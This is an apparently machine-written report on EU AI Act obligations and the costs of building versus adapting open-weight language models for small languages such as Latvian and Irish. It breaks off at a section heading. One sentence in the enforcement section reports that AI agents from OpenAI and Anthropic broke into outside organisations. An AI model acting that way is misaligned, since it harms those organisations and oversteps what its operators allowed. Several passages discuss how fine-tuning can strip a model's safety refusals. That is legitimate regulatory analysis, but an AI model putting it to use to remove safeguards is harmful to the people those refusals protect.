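# Compliance costs and the adaptation of foreign open-weight models to small languages

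## Small languages, open-weight models and the choice between building and adapting

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The companies behind the best-known models train them mainly on English and a few other widely written languages. Latvian, Irish, Icelandic and Slovene get far less attention. These are small languages, meaning that each has too little digital text, or too few customers, to attract much investment from large AI developers. A language with tens of millions of speakers, such as Amharic, can also be small by this definition.

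Many of the firms, universities and volunteer groups that serve small languages adapt an existing model instead of building their own. They download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and train it further on text in their language. The organisation that made the model is the original developer, and the group that reworks it is the adapting developer. European Union law now puts duties on whoever places such a model on the market, and these duties may lead small developers to adapt other people's models. The price of computing and the shortage of text could have the same effect.

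### How a language model is made

Work starts with the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces (tokens) that the model processes. Most developers build it using byte-pair encoding. As the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) explains, this procedure starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary holds some 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several tokens.

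The next step is pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of tokens through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning makes the model usable by training it further on a much smaller set of requests with good answers. Safety tuning usually accompanies or follows this step, and trains the model to decline harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones with care. Some organisations publish a model before completing these steps. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, a model with 9 billion parameters from an EU-funded consortium, carries the warning that it is "not instruction-tuned or safety-aligned yet".

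Developers who start from someone else's base model skip pre-training, which takes nearly all the computing. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a one-billion-parameter model from scratch at Aalto University for 13 European languages. Pre-training ran for about 12 days on 128 processors of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, or some 37,000 processor-hours. Instruction tuning took about 25 hours on four faster processors, or about 100 processor-hours.

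### Tokenisers and small languages

A developer who adapts an existing model cannot avoid the original tokeniser, which usually reflects a sample of text containing a great deal of English. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *All languages are NOT created (tokenized) equal* ran "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" through the tokeniser of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and got nine tokens, one per word. The Icelandic version, "Hinn fljóti brúni refur hoppar yfir lata hundinn", has eight words but produced 22 tokens.

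Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, shows where such splits fall. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 cuts the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" (*vidpovidalnist* in Latin letters) into four pieces, vid-povi-dal-nist, which roughly follow the word's own parts. The tokeniser of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cuts it into nine, v-i-d-pov-i-d-aln-i-st. The share of the vocabulary that goes to Ukrainian matters more than the vocabulary's total size. Meta's Llama 3.3 has a smaller vocabulary than Qwen3 but splits the word into only four pieces.

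Adding missing words to a tokeniser's vocabulary does not always help, because the tokeniser applies its merges in a fixed order. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Finnish word *aikaisemmin*, "earlier". If a tokeniser applies its English merges first, it joins *e* to *m* and *m* to *in*, and then it can never form the Finnish word, even though the word is in its vocabulary.

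Newer tokenisers do better than GPT-3's, but the gap remains. Ovcharov averaged six of them over translations of the same texts and counted 1.23 tokens per word for English, 2.28 for Irish, 2.78 for Estonian, 2.97 for Latvian and 3.10 for Maltese. Part of this gap comes from the languages themselves. *Tokenizer Bench*, a comparison by the Latvian language-technology firm Tilde, cautions that equal figures would be the wrong goal, because Finnish and German build long compounds that a tokeniser ought to split. Signe and colleagues control for such differences by comparing each tokeniser with one they trained only on the language in question. The Llama 3 tokeniser produces 83 percent more tokens for Finnish than the Finnish-only one, but 2 percent fewer for English than the English-only one. Finnish grammar cannot account for the 83 percent, since both Finnish counts come from the same sentences.

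Extra tokens raise the price of using a commercial model, because providers charge by the token. They also slow the model down, because it generates one token at a time, and they take up more of its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and found that the median one needs 1.88 times as many tokens as English under GPT-5's tokeniser. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many. Bambara in the N'Ko script needs almost nine times as many, which leaves its users about 11 percent of the context that English users have. A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids per-token fees, but extra tokens still add computing time. For a model of 30 billion parameters, Signe and colleagues put the processing time for Telugu with Gemma 3's tokeniser at 1.73 times what a Telugu-only tokeniser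 would need.

Training also becomes more expensive, probably in rough proportion to the number of tokens. Developers normally cut training text into sequences of a set length, so twice the tokens gives twice as many sequences and about twice the work. A thought exercise in *The Token Tax* (2025) has training costs quadruple when tokens double, because the model compares every token in a passage with every other, but this estimate seems too high. An experiment by Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, supports the lower figure. They replaced 16,000 little-used tokens in a Llama 3 vocabulary with Estonian ones, which shrank the same body of Estonian and English text from 7.2 to 5.3 billion tokens. Training time fell almost proportionally, by 26 percent.

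It is much less certain that a better tokeniser also makes a better model. The Estonian experiment showed no clear gain, and the larger of its two models did slightly worse on translation into Estonian and on reading comprehension. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2024), in *UCCIX*, adapted a Llama 2 model to Irish with and without extra Irish tokens. The version with the extra tokens was better at sorting texts by topic and answering questions, but worse at filling in missing words (75 percent correct against 80). Signe and colleagues call the effect on quality contentious, which is consistent with these results. The firm case for repairing a tokeniser is that it lowers running costs. *Krikri* (2025), a Greek adaptation of Llama 3.1, added some 21,000 tokens, which cut Greek from 2.73 tokens per word to 1.65 and left English at 1.33.

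### Open weights and open source

Repairs of this kind require the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter its vocabulary, train it further and, if the licence allows, publish the result. The original developer cannot practically recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Customers who use a model through an API, a connection to the provider's computers, can only send requests and receive answers, though some providers also offer limited fine-tuning on their own terms.

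An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. An open-source software licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a program for any purpose, and the human-readable code comes with it. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that code is the training software and training data, and most original developers do not release the data. Meta releases Llama's weights under its own licence, which sets conditions on use. OpenEuroLLM releases Prelude under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and also publishes the training data, training configuration and evaluations.

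A developer adapting a model with access only to its weights can retrain it, but cannot look up how much Latvian was in the pre-training data. It also cannot see which harmful requests the original developer used in safety tuning, or in what languages.

### Four ways to get a model for a small language

A developer can train from scratch. This gives control over everything, beginning with the tokeniser. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages and adjusted its tokeniser until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of the 17 languages they cared about most. The cost shows up in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A standard approximation is

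C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out the error and the corrections. For TildeOpen, with 2 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

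more than three times the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission, in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, treats as an indication that a language model is a general-purpose one. D counts repeated text every time it passes through. Tilde had 9.8 billion distinct Latvian tokens, against 397 billion English ones, and used the Latvian about 2.35 times over. The run took roughly 1.5 million processor-hours. Tilde did not buy them on the market: according to The Recursive's *AI Shouldn’t Be English-Centric*, an interview with its chief executive, the firm won an EU competition that came with 2 million hours on LUMI.

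The second way is continued pre-training, in which the developer takes a foreign base model and trains it further on text prediction, now in the small language. Tran and colleagues had 1.8 billion characters of Irish after cleaning, far too little to train a model from scratch. They compared several open-weight models on a sample of Irish text, picked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and added 10,000 Irish tokens to its vocabulary of 32,000. They trained it first on a small set of English sentences paired with Irish translations, to link the two languages, then on the Irish corpus, and finished with instruction tuning. By the formula above, one pass through that corpus takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one nine-thousandth of the TildeOpen figure.

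On an Irish version of MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers that GPT-4 marks out of ten, the adapted model scored 5.01, compared with 1.94 for Meta's own chat version of the same model. On the English version, the score fell from 6.65 to 5.82. Further training had overwritten some of the model's earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety tuning can be lost in the same way. Users of the small language still benefit. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that a Slovene adaptation of Gemma 3 beat its starting model in every evaluation.

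A cheaper route is to fine-tune a foreign instruction-tuned model on examples of the desired behaviour, written in the small language. The developer needs far less text and starts with a model that already follows instructions and refuses some requests. But such examples teach grammar and vocabulary poorly, so the approach suits languages that the original model already handles tolerably. *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters* (Vreš, Božič and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gervásio, a model whose developers used only this method, but it is for Portuguese, which has plenty of text.

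Finally, a developer can build a product on the model without changing it, either with downloaded weights or through an API. This can work well. When Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched a leaderboard for Irish, first place went to Google's Gemini Flash, a general commercial model available through an API. It beat larger models, including other Gemini models in some tests, and the agency noted that recent progress has not always favoured languages like Irish. A firm that relies on such a model cannot control whether the next version will handle Irish as well.

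### The claim that regulation favours adaptation

A law may require the developer of a model to write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training text, adopt a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, assess their risks. Much of this work costs the same whether the model has one million users or three hundred million, so the cost per user is higher for a firm that sells only in Latvian than for a large company. If the law requires little of those who modify existing models, each new duty on developers makes building a model more expensive relative to adapting one, and small firms end up adapting models made by others.

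The claim becomes more serious if the original developer did its safety tuning mainly in English and adaptation weakens that tuning. The heaviest duties would still fall on a company abroad that has never tested the adapted model in Latvian. A law meant to make AI safer would then have moved small-language users onto models that nobody has checked in their language.

There is an obvious weak point. Compliance costs change a decision only if the decision was close. Let G be the amount by which a developer would be better off building than adapting if there were no rules, and let R_b and R_a be the costs of compliance for a builder and an adapter. Regulation tips the choice from building to adapting only when

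0 < G < R_b − R_a.

If G is negative, the developer adapts anyway and the rules don't affect the choice. G is probably negative for many small languages. Vreš and colleagues called training from scratch unfeasible because they had about 11 billion tokens of Slovene, against the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. That shortage rules out a model trained on Slovene alone, but developers can pool languages, as Tilde did with 34. When public money pays for the computing, G can rise slightly above zero. An effect of regulation would therefore be most likely to appear among subsidised builders.

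The claim combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The question of choice is whether developers who adapt models would have built their own under lighter rules, which can be judged from costs, dates and the developers' stated reasons. Experiments can largely answer the safety question of how far adaptation weakens a model's refusals and how the adapted model behaves in the small language. Responsibility is a legal question about who must test the adapted model and who is responsible for the harm if no one did. The questions of safety and responsibility would remain even if lighter rules would not have changed developers' choices. If developers adapt models only because of price and scarcity, their users still face the same models with the same gaps, and lighter rules for builders would not close those gaps.

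## When European law treats a developer as the provider of a model

Whether a small-language developer has obligations under the AI Act depends on the meaning of "provider". The Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that trains a large model and sells access to it is clearly a provider. The definition is less clear about a Latvian firm that retrains an American model, or a university whose model is small.

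Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the answer in most such cases depends on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

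### Which models the rules cover

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to measure, the Commission uses an indicative criterion. Training the model must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The FLOP threshold is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Under that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large body of training data counts as general, and the Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as typical for such a model.

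By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3. Larger models get there much sooner. Seven billion parameters need 2.4 trillion tokens, and 30 billion need fewer than 600 billion. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses

6 × (9 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

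and is in scope, as is Tilde's model. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10^22, and the Commission would presume that it is not general-purpose.

Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying processor time by speed. Each chip in LUMI has a theoretical peak of about 383 trillion operations per second. No training run sustains that peak, but even at that speed MiniLingua's 37,000 processor-hours would come to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the threshold.

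The criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the guidelines allow for exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs one narrow task. The same reasoning would probably exempt a model that only translates between English and Latvian. In exceptional cases, a model below the compute threshold counts as general-purpose because it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

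The Commission's consultation draft of spring 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final guidelines. That would have covered the 7-billion-parameter model above and probably a number of university projects. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 because several of its own examples below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not regard as typical of the models the law should cover. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

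A developer whose model is large enough becomes a provider only when it places the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The activity can be commercial even if the model is free. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading its weights to a public repository (the developer, not the repository's host, is then the provider) and building the model into a mobile app. A university or volunteer group with no commercial purpose can reasonably argue that it is not a provider, but the Commission's guidelines do not settle the point. They refer readers to the EU's general guide to product rules and to case-by-case assessment. When a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM publishes a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

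### What a provider has to do

Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. The provider must draw up technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must give a second set of documents to firms that want to build the model into their products. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices in which rights-holders reserve rights to their works. And it must publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties and one from Article 54, which requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market.

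These duties do not require anyone to make a model refuse harmful requests. Article 53 requires the provider to document how it tested the model. Article 55 requires adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but it covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks they pose at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

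Developers of models for small languages are far below that threshold. A model with 30 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, and Tilde used about one twenty-eighth of that compute. A developer of Tilde's size must therefore provide documentation, but the rules for models do not require it to check whether its model refuses dangerous requests in Latvian.

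### When an adapting developer becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's view is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

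If a developer retrains all of a model's parameters, N is the same in both runs and cancels out:

C_new / C_original ≈ (6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original.

An adapting developer therefore crosses the one-third threshold if it trains on more than one token for every three that the original developer used. For an 8-billion-parameter model first trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion tokens. Adapting it with 100 billion tokens, a large amount for a small language, uses 0.67 percent of the original compute. Vreš and colleagues would have to train such a model on their 11 billion tokens of Slovene about 450 times to reach a third. The Irish adaptation of Llama 2 was even further from the threshold. Meta had trained the 13-billion-parameter original on 2 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and one pass through the Irish corpus took roughly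 one four-thousandth of that.

To apply this test, an adapting developer needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which original developers do not always publish. If the adapting developer cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission in effect assumes that the original developer used only the minimum compute for a model of that class.

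Adapters of large models fare badly under this assumption. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens uses

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is over the substitute line. If the adapting developer knows that the original run covered 15 trillion tokens, the same work is again 0.67 percent of the original compute and has no legal consequence.

| What the developer does | Compute used (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Provider of a general-purpose model? |
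|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a 9-billion model on 10 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes |
| Builds a 7-billion model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Presumably not |
| Adapts an 8-billion model, first trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^23 | No |
| Adapts a 70-billion model, first trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |
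| Adapts an 8-billion model with 100 billion tokens, original compute unknown | 4.8 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^22 | No |
| Adapts a 70-billion model with 100 billion tokens, original compute unknown | 4.2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The substitute threshold should rarely matter. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with only 10^23 FLOP would have seen about 240 billion tokens, an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. To stay under the one-third rule while training on 100 billion new tokens, a developer needs good evidence that the original run used more than 300 billion. Under the guidelines, developers may use any estimation method accurate to within 30 percent and are expected to document their assumptions. It would be wise to keep this record when adapting a large model whose maker has not disclosed how it was trained.

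Suppose a developer trains the 7-billion-parameter model from the second row on another 400 billion tokens. This adds 20 percent to the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, but brings the total to just over 10^23 FLOP. It is unclear whether the developer has made a general-purpose model out of one that was not, because the guidelines' rules on modification cover only models that were already general-purpose.

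A developer that becomes a provider by modifying a model has fewer obligations than the original model's developer. Its documentation need cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. The duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk are not reduced in this way. If the original model carries such risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on those duties.

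A developer whose adaptation falls below the threshold has no obligations under Articles 53 to 55. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the standard forms for documentation and training summaries request information from original providers about modified versions, but the Act does not require modifiers to give those providers any. The original developer may therefore never learn that someone has retrained its model in a language such as Latvian.

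Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify, because the original developer keeps the weights. The Commission considers that control of the weights may be important in deciding whether the original developer or the API user has modified the model.

### What open-source release changes

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data or about how the developer respected copyright. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

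To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. Apache 2.0 meets the licence condition, but Meta's Llama licences do not, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and the guidelines list such thresholds among the disqualifying terms. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use, which a university might choose because its training text came with the same limit, also fails. A licence may forbid dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

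The developer may not charge for the model either. Offering it only through a paid platform, or through a free one that shows paid advertisements, counts as charging. Selling optional support, or a premium version alongside weights that anyone can download, does not, so a small firm can still earn some money from an open model. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises.

The exemption removes the documents that would help adapting developers most. The original developer of a fully open model must describe the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, but need not supply the fuller account of training and testing data that other providers must give to firms building on their models. Older models come with even less documentation, because the original developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, have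 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under these rules, regulation could push developers from building to adapting only if they plan a model of more than 10^23 FLOP, and few of the groups that serve small languages do. Below that threshold, neither builders nor adapters have obligations under Article 53, so the rules for models create no difference in compliance costs (R_b − R_a = 0). Above it, a builder with an open licence must provide a copyright policy and a training summary, and a builder with a closed model must meet all the Article 53 obligations. A developer who adapts a model and stays below the one-third threshold still has none.

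### Models whose makers exclude Europe

The original developer is normally the provider of its model, even if it first supplied the model outside the EU and another firm later brought it in as part of a product. Paragraph 59 of the guidelines makes an exception if the original developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's integration into systems meant for that market. In that case, a firm that integrates the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider, whether or not it has adapted the model.

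A firm would take the original developer's place however much compute it used, even if it trained such a model on only ten million more tokens, or on none. Developers who become providers by modifying a model have duties only for the modification, but paragraph 59 has no such limit. Read literally, it could make a small firm responsible for documenting trillions of tokens of training data that it has never seen.

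The licences of the original models behind the adaptations described so far (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3) contain no general exclusion of Europe. Apache 2.0, the licence of Prelude and of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, grants worldwide rights. The clearest exclusions are in the licences that the Chinese company Tencent wrote for its Hunyuan models in 2024 and 2025, which by their terms do not apply in the European Union. A developer that built a Latvian product on Hunyuan would breach the licence and also become the model's provider under the AI Act.

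Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withhold the licence from people living in the EU and from companies based there, but allow Europeans to use products that others have built with the model. Because the terms permit some use on the EU market, they are probably not the clear exclusion that paragraph 59 requires, and Meta would remain the provider if an American firm sold a Llama 4 product in Latvia. A Latvian firm could not lawfully adapt Llama 4 itself, because the terms deny it a licence.

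### Objections to counting compute

The Commission's main argument for its test is that it is easy to apply. Many organisations have to work out whether they are providers, and most developers can estimate their training compute, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A list of capabilities would be harder to write and to check. For modifications, the Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed number because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed line would treat adapters of large models more harshly, as the substitute line does. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and leaves open the use of benchmarks later. It also acknowledges that few modifications may now reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

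The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model changed. The Irish adaptation more than doubled Llama 2's score in Irish conversation with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Most people would call that a significant change in capability, at least for speakers of Irish, but the compute used was more than a thousand times too small to count as one under the one-third rule.

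The test fits the loss of safety tuning even less well. A model that stops refusing harmful requests does not become more general or, in the usual sense, more capable. Its systemic risk does not change either, because the Act ties that term to the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter model could lose all its refusals without meeting any of the Commission's three grounds for treating the modifier as a new provider.

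In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification introduces new risks or makes existing ones worse. The review could catch a modification that uses little compute but removes refusals, which a pure compute test cannot do. It also requires judgement from every adapting developer, including a volunteer group with no lawyer, a burden the Commission wanted to avoid. The Commission's position is easier to defend if small modifications are mostly harmless, but the case for the hybrid test is stronger if a few hours of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety tuning, provided that someone supplies small developers with a review they can carry out.

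Another proposal keeps compute as the only measure and lowers the threshold from a third to 15 percent. This would change nothing for small languages. A developer adapting the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would reach the threshold at 2.25 trillion new tokens instead of 5 trillion. The lower figure is still about 200 times the size of the Slovene corpus. A fraction small enough to catch adaptation to a language with 10 billion tokens would probably also catch ordinary fine-tuning elsewhere.

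A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. A developer planning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens could use 2.3 trillion instead, finish at 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP and presumably avoid the obligations. The model would probably lose little quality from the 8 percent cut in data, and it would be no more or less safe for its users. The margin of error makes the threshold slightly less exact, since a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^22 may have used 1.1 × 10^23. The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it is capable enough, so stopping short is a less certain way to avoid the obligations. Developers who adapt existing models have no such incentive, because they are nowhere near the one-third threshold that applies to them.

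### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) records that the start date for enforcement against model providers did not change.

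The Commission can now request information, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and order a recall. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any firm with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million. In the first year the AI Office relied on technical talks with providers, and it intends to continue them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of a later Commission FAQ, reports that the office expects to use its formal powers where voluntary discussions are not enough.

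The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who works as a representative for model providers. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to the news site Euractiv. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv's article, reports that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of use, and had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

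Virkkunen did not name them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have been named in this coverage. They received requests after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. None of these accounts mentions a small-language developer or a firm that had adapted someone else's model.

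Small builders may still be among the 30. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Neither reason depends on size, and even a builder that releases its model as open source must publish the summary. A developer that adapts a model and stays under the one-third line does not have to publish one, so the Commission would have no missing summary to ask about.

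Such a developer is more likely to deal with the AI Office as a complainant. The Act lets firms that build systems on a general-purpose model complain about its provider, and Mätzler notes that the office has opened a reporting channel for them. A Latvian firm could use this channel if the maker of a closed model withheld the documentation that Article 53 requires. The firm would have weaker grounds if the model answered dangerous questions in Latvian that it refused in English, because Article 53 does not require providers to prevent this.

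## What building, adapting and complying each cost

Regulation tips a developer into adapting only where building was the better choice by less than the extra compliance cost for builders. To put figures into that condition, 0 < G < R_b − R_a, it helps to split G, the advantage of building, into two differences:

G = (V_b − V_a) − (C_b − C_a)

V is what the finished model is worth to the developer and C is what it costs to make, for a builder (b) and an adapter (a). The condition then becomes

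C_b − C_a < V_b − V_a < (C_b − C_a) + (R_b − R_a).

Without rules, a firm builds its own model if that model would be worth more than an adapted one by at least the extra cost of making it. Rules for builders raise this threshold by R_b − R_a, the extra cost of complying as a builder rather than as an adapter. Only firms whose gain from building falls between the old and new thresholds switch from building to adapting.

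A compliance cost that is the same for builders and adapters doesn't affect the choice between building and adapting. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants in Latvian must meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems whichever model it uses. If that costs €300,000, R_b and R_a both rise by that amount, and the difference between them stays the same. The firm might abandon the product because of the cost, but the cost gives it no reason to prefer a foreign model to its own.

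### The price of a training run

Training cost is the number of processor-hours multiplied by the hourly price, which varies widely. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes $2. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's hourly price of $14.208 for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as the widely used H100. That is equivalent to roughly $6.25 per H100-hour. The calculations below use $2 as the low price and $6.25 as the high one.

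Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, is one of two models with 70 billion parameters that allow a fair comparison. According to *Apertus* (2025), the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on H100-generation chips, excluding failures and downtime. That comes to $12 million at the low price of $2 an hour and $37.5 million at the high price of $6.25. The developers think they could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads.

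In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque by training it further. Their 70-billion-parameter run took 16,005 hours on A100s, an older and slower chip. At the low price, that comes to $32,000, or 1/375 of the Apertus figure. They had first trained 17 smaller models to find the best training method, and all their experiments took 39,879 hours, or about $80,000.

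| Model | Method | Processor-hours | At $2 | At $6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Built | 6,000,000 | $12,000,000 | $37,500,000 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Built | 184,320 | $369,000 | $1,152,000 |
| Basque Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Adapted | 16,005 | $32,000 | $100,000 |
| A 1.3-billion research model | Built | 1,000 | $2,000 | $6,250 |
| Basque Llama 3.1 base, 8 billion | Adapted | 960 | $1,900 | $6,000 |
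| GemMaroc, for Moroccan Arabic | Fine-tuned | 48 | $100 | $300 |

The high price overstates the cost of the Llama 2 run and the larger Basque run because both used A100s. The Llama 2 figure comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and the Moroccan one from *GemMaroc* (2025). *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes an earlier Basque project that needed 836 A100-hours for three training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

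Building a model can be an inexpensive option. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,000 H100-hours, so a university could train one for a few thousand dollars. Its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, is less than a hundredth of the 10^23 FLOP at which the AI Act's model duties begin, but the developers who might face those duties want much larger models.

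Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model is a better guide to their costs. Training it with 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP would take 250,000 chip-hours if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the speed that *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* assumes. The runs in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* reached about half that speed, which would double the time to about 500,000 chip-hours. Renting the chips for those hours would cost $1 million at the low price and $3.1 million at the high one.

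### Free time on public supercomputers

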